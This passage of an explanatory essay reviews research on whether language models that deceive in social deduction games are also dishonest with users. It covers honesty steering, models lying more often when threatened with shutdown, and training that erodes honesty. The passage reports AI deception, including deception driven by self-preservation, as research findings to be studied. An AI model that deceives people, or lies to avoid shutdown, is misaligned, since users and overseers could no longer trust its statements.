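Ahn and colleagues expected more honest models to be worse impostors. Across the 12 models in their Minecraft games, the correlation between a model's MASK honesty score and its win rate as an impostor was −0.16 (p = 0.61). The negative sign fits their hypothesis, but with only 12 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.45. Gemma 4 26B and Kimi K2.5 had similar honesty scores, 55 and 58, but Kimi won nearly twice as often as Gemma when playing the impostor.

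The correlation between the win rate and MASK scores is likely to be weak, because the win rate mostly measures capability, while MASK is meant to measure how readily a model lies under pressure. A model could be honest with users and still lie skilfully when the rules of a game permit it.

MASK shares some of the games' problems. The scenario about the President comes from MASK, and when Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had most likely written such prompts, the model often named AI researchers, including safety researchers. Even a strong correlation might therefore connect two kinds of role-play and be weak evidence of how a model treats real users.

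### A shared pattern inside the models

Better evidence of a connection comes from steering a model's internal activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* derived a steering direction for honesty from scenarios that didn't involve a game. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which an affected user asks a model about a mistake it made in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in some code. They instructed the model to report the mistake truthfully in one version and to deflect the question in the other, then used the difference between the activations in the two versions as the steering direction.

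Their strongest method of steering Llama 3.3 in this direction raised the model's MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. The same method nearly stopped impostors from winning in Among Us. Casey and colleagues later applied the approach to Qwen3.6-27B in *Four Bridges*. The model deceived the other agents in 86% of games without steering and in none at the strongest setting. Training the model to answer honestly, with a method also developed outside games, reduced the rate to 6%.

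These results suggest that admitting a mistake to a user and being honest with other players have something in common inside the model, which is a reason not to dismiss deception in games as a completely separate behaviour. But the common element might be broader than honesty. Steering could make a model more willing to disclose whatever its instructions contain, including that it is an impostor or which room is deadly.

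The deflecting version of each scenario was also an instructed role, so the steering pattern may separate openness from role-played dishonesty without capturing what happens when a model misleads a user on its own initiative. The experiments show that making a model more honest outside games can also make it more honest in them, but not that a model that deceives well in games is more likely to deceive its users.

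### Whether it matters that it is a game

The chance to win doesn't always make a model lie. *Lying to Win* (2026) tested three models in a game while changing what was at stake. None of them deceived the other side when there was no threat or when the instructions mentioned only winning and losing. When the instructions threatened the model with shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived in 26.7% of games and Qwen3 235B in 42.0%, while GPT-4o still deceived in none.

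So a model's behaviour can change sharply when the stakes are described differently, even if the rules stay the same. The models may have treated the shutdown threat as more serious, or as a cue for a familiar story about an AI trying to survive. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the rates alone.

Raising the stakes for the other players had much less effect in *Four Bridges*. In one condition, the informed agent learned that the deadly room was permanently fatal. Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 100% to 76%, but every other model stayed within ten percentage points of its earlier rate. This may be because the models didn't take a death in a game seriously. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that models treating the setting as a game may care less about the consequences than they would in real use.

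None of these experiments compares the same situation with and without the appearance of a game. Researchers could adapt *Four Bridges* by replacing the rooms with four computer servers, one of which will lose its users' data. Each agent would need a server for its own client, and one agent would know which server was faulty. If that agent warned the others much more often than in the original game, the original deception rate would mostly reflect how models behave in games. If it warned them about as often, the original results would be more worrying.

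### Whether training on games makes models less honest

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the small model that He and colleagues trained on social games. When the model later acted as an assistant with bad news to hide, reinforcement learning had changed how it misled people more than how often. But the model also learned to play on the honest side, so we can't attribute the change to practice at deception.

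Other kinds of training can make a model dishonest in unrelated settings. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that models behaved more dishonestly when examples of misaligned behaviour made up as little as 1% of otherwise ordinary training data. A small share of biased users in simulated conversations also reduced honesty. The misaligned examples weren't moves in a game, so a model trained on them was probably less likely to limit the behaviour to a special setting.

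That difference could matter. Anthropic has studied inoculation prompting, in which training instructions ask for or permit the unwanted behaviour in an attempt to stop the model from learning it as a general habit. Anthropic has compared this to Mafia, where we learn little about a friend's ethics from their lies because lying is part of the game.

By this reasoning, training a model to lie as a werewolf should damage its honesty less than training it on lies nobody permitted. The evidence comes from other behaviours, such as cheating on programming tasks, so the comparison with Mafia is only an analogy so far. Anthropic also found it hard to predict which instructions would work well, and found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.
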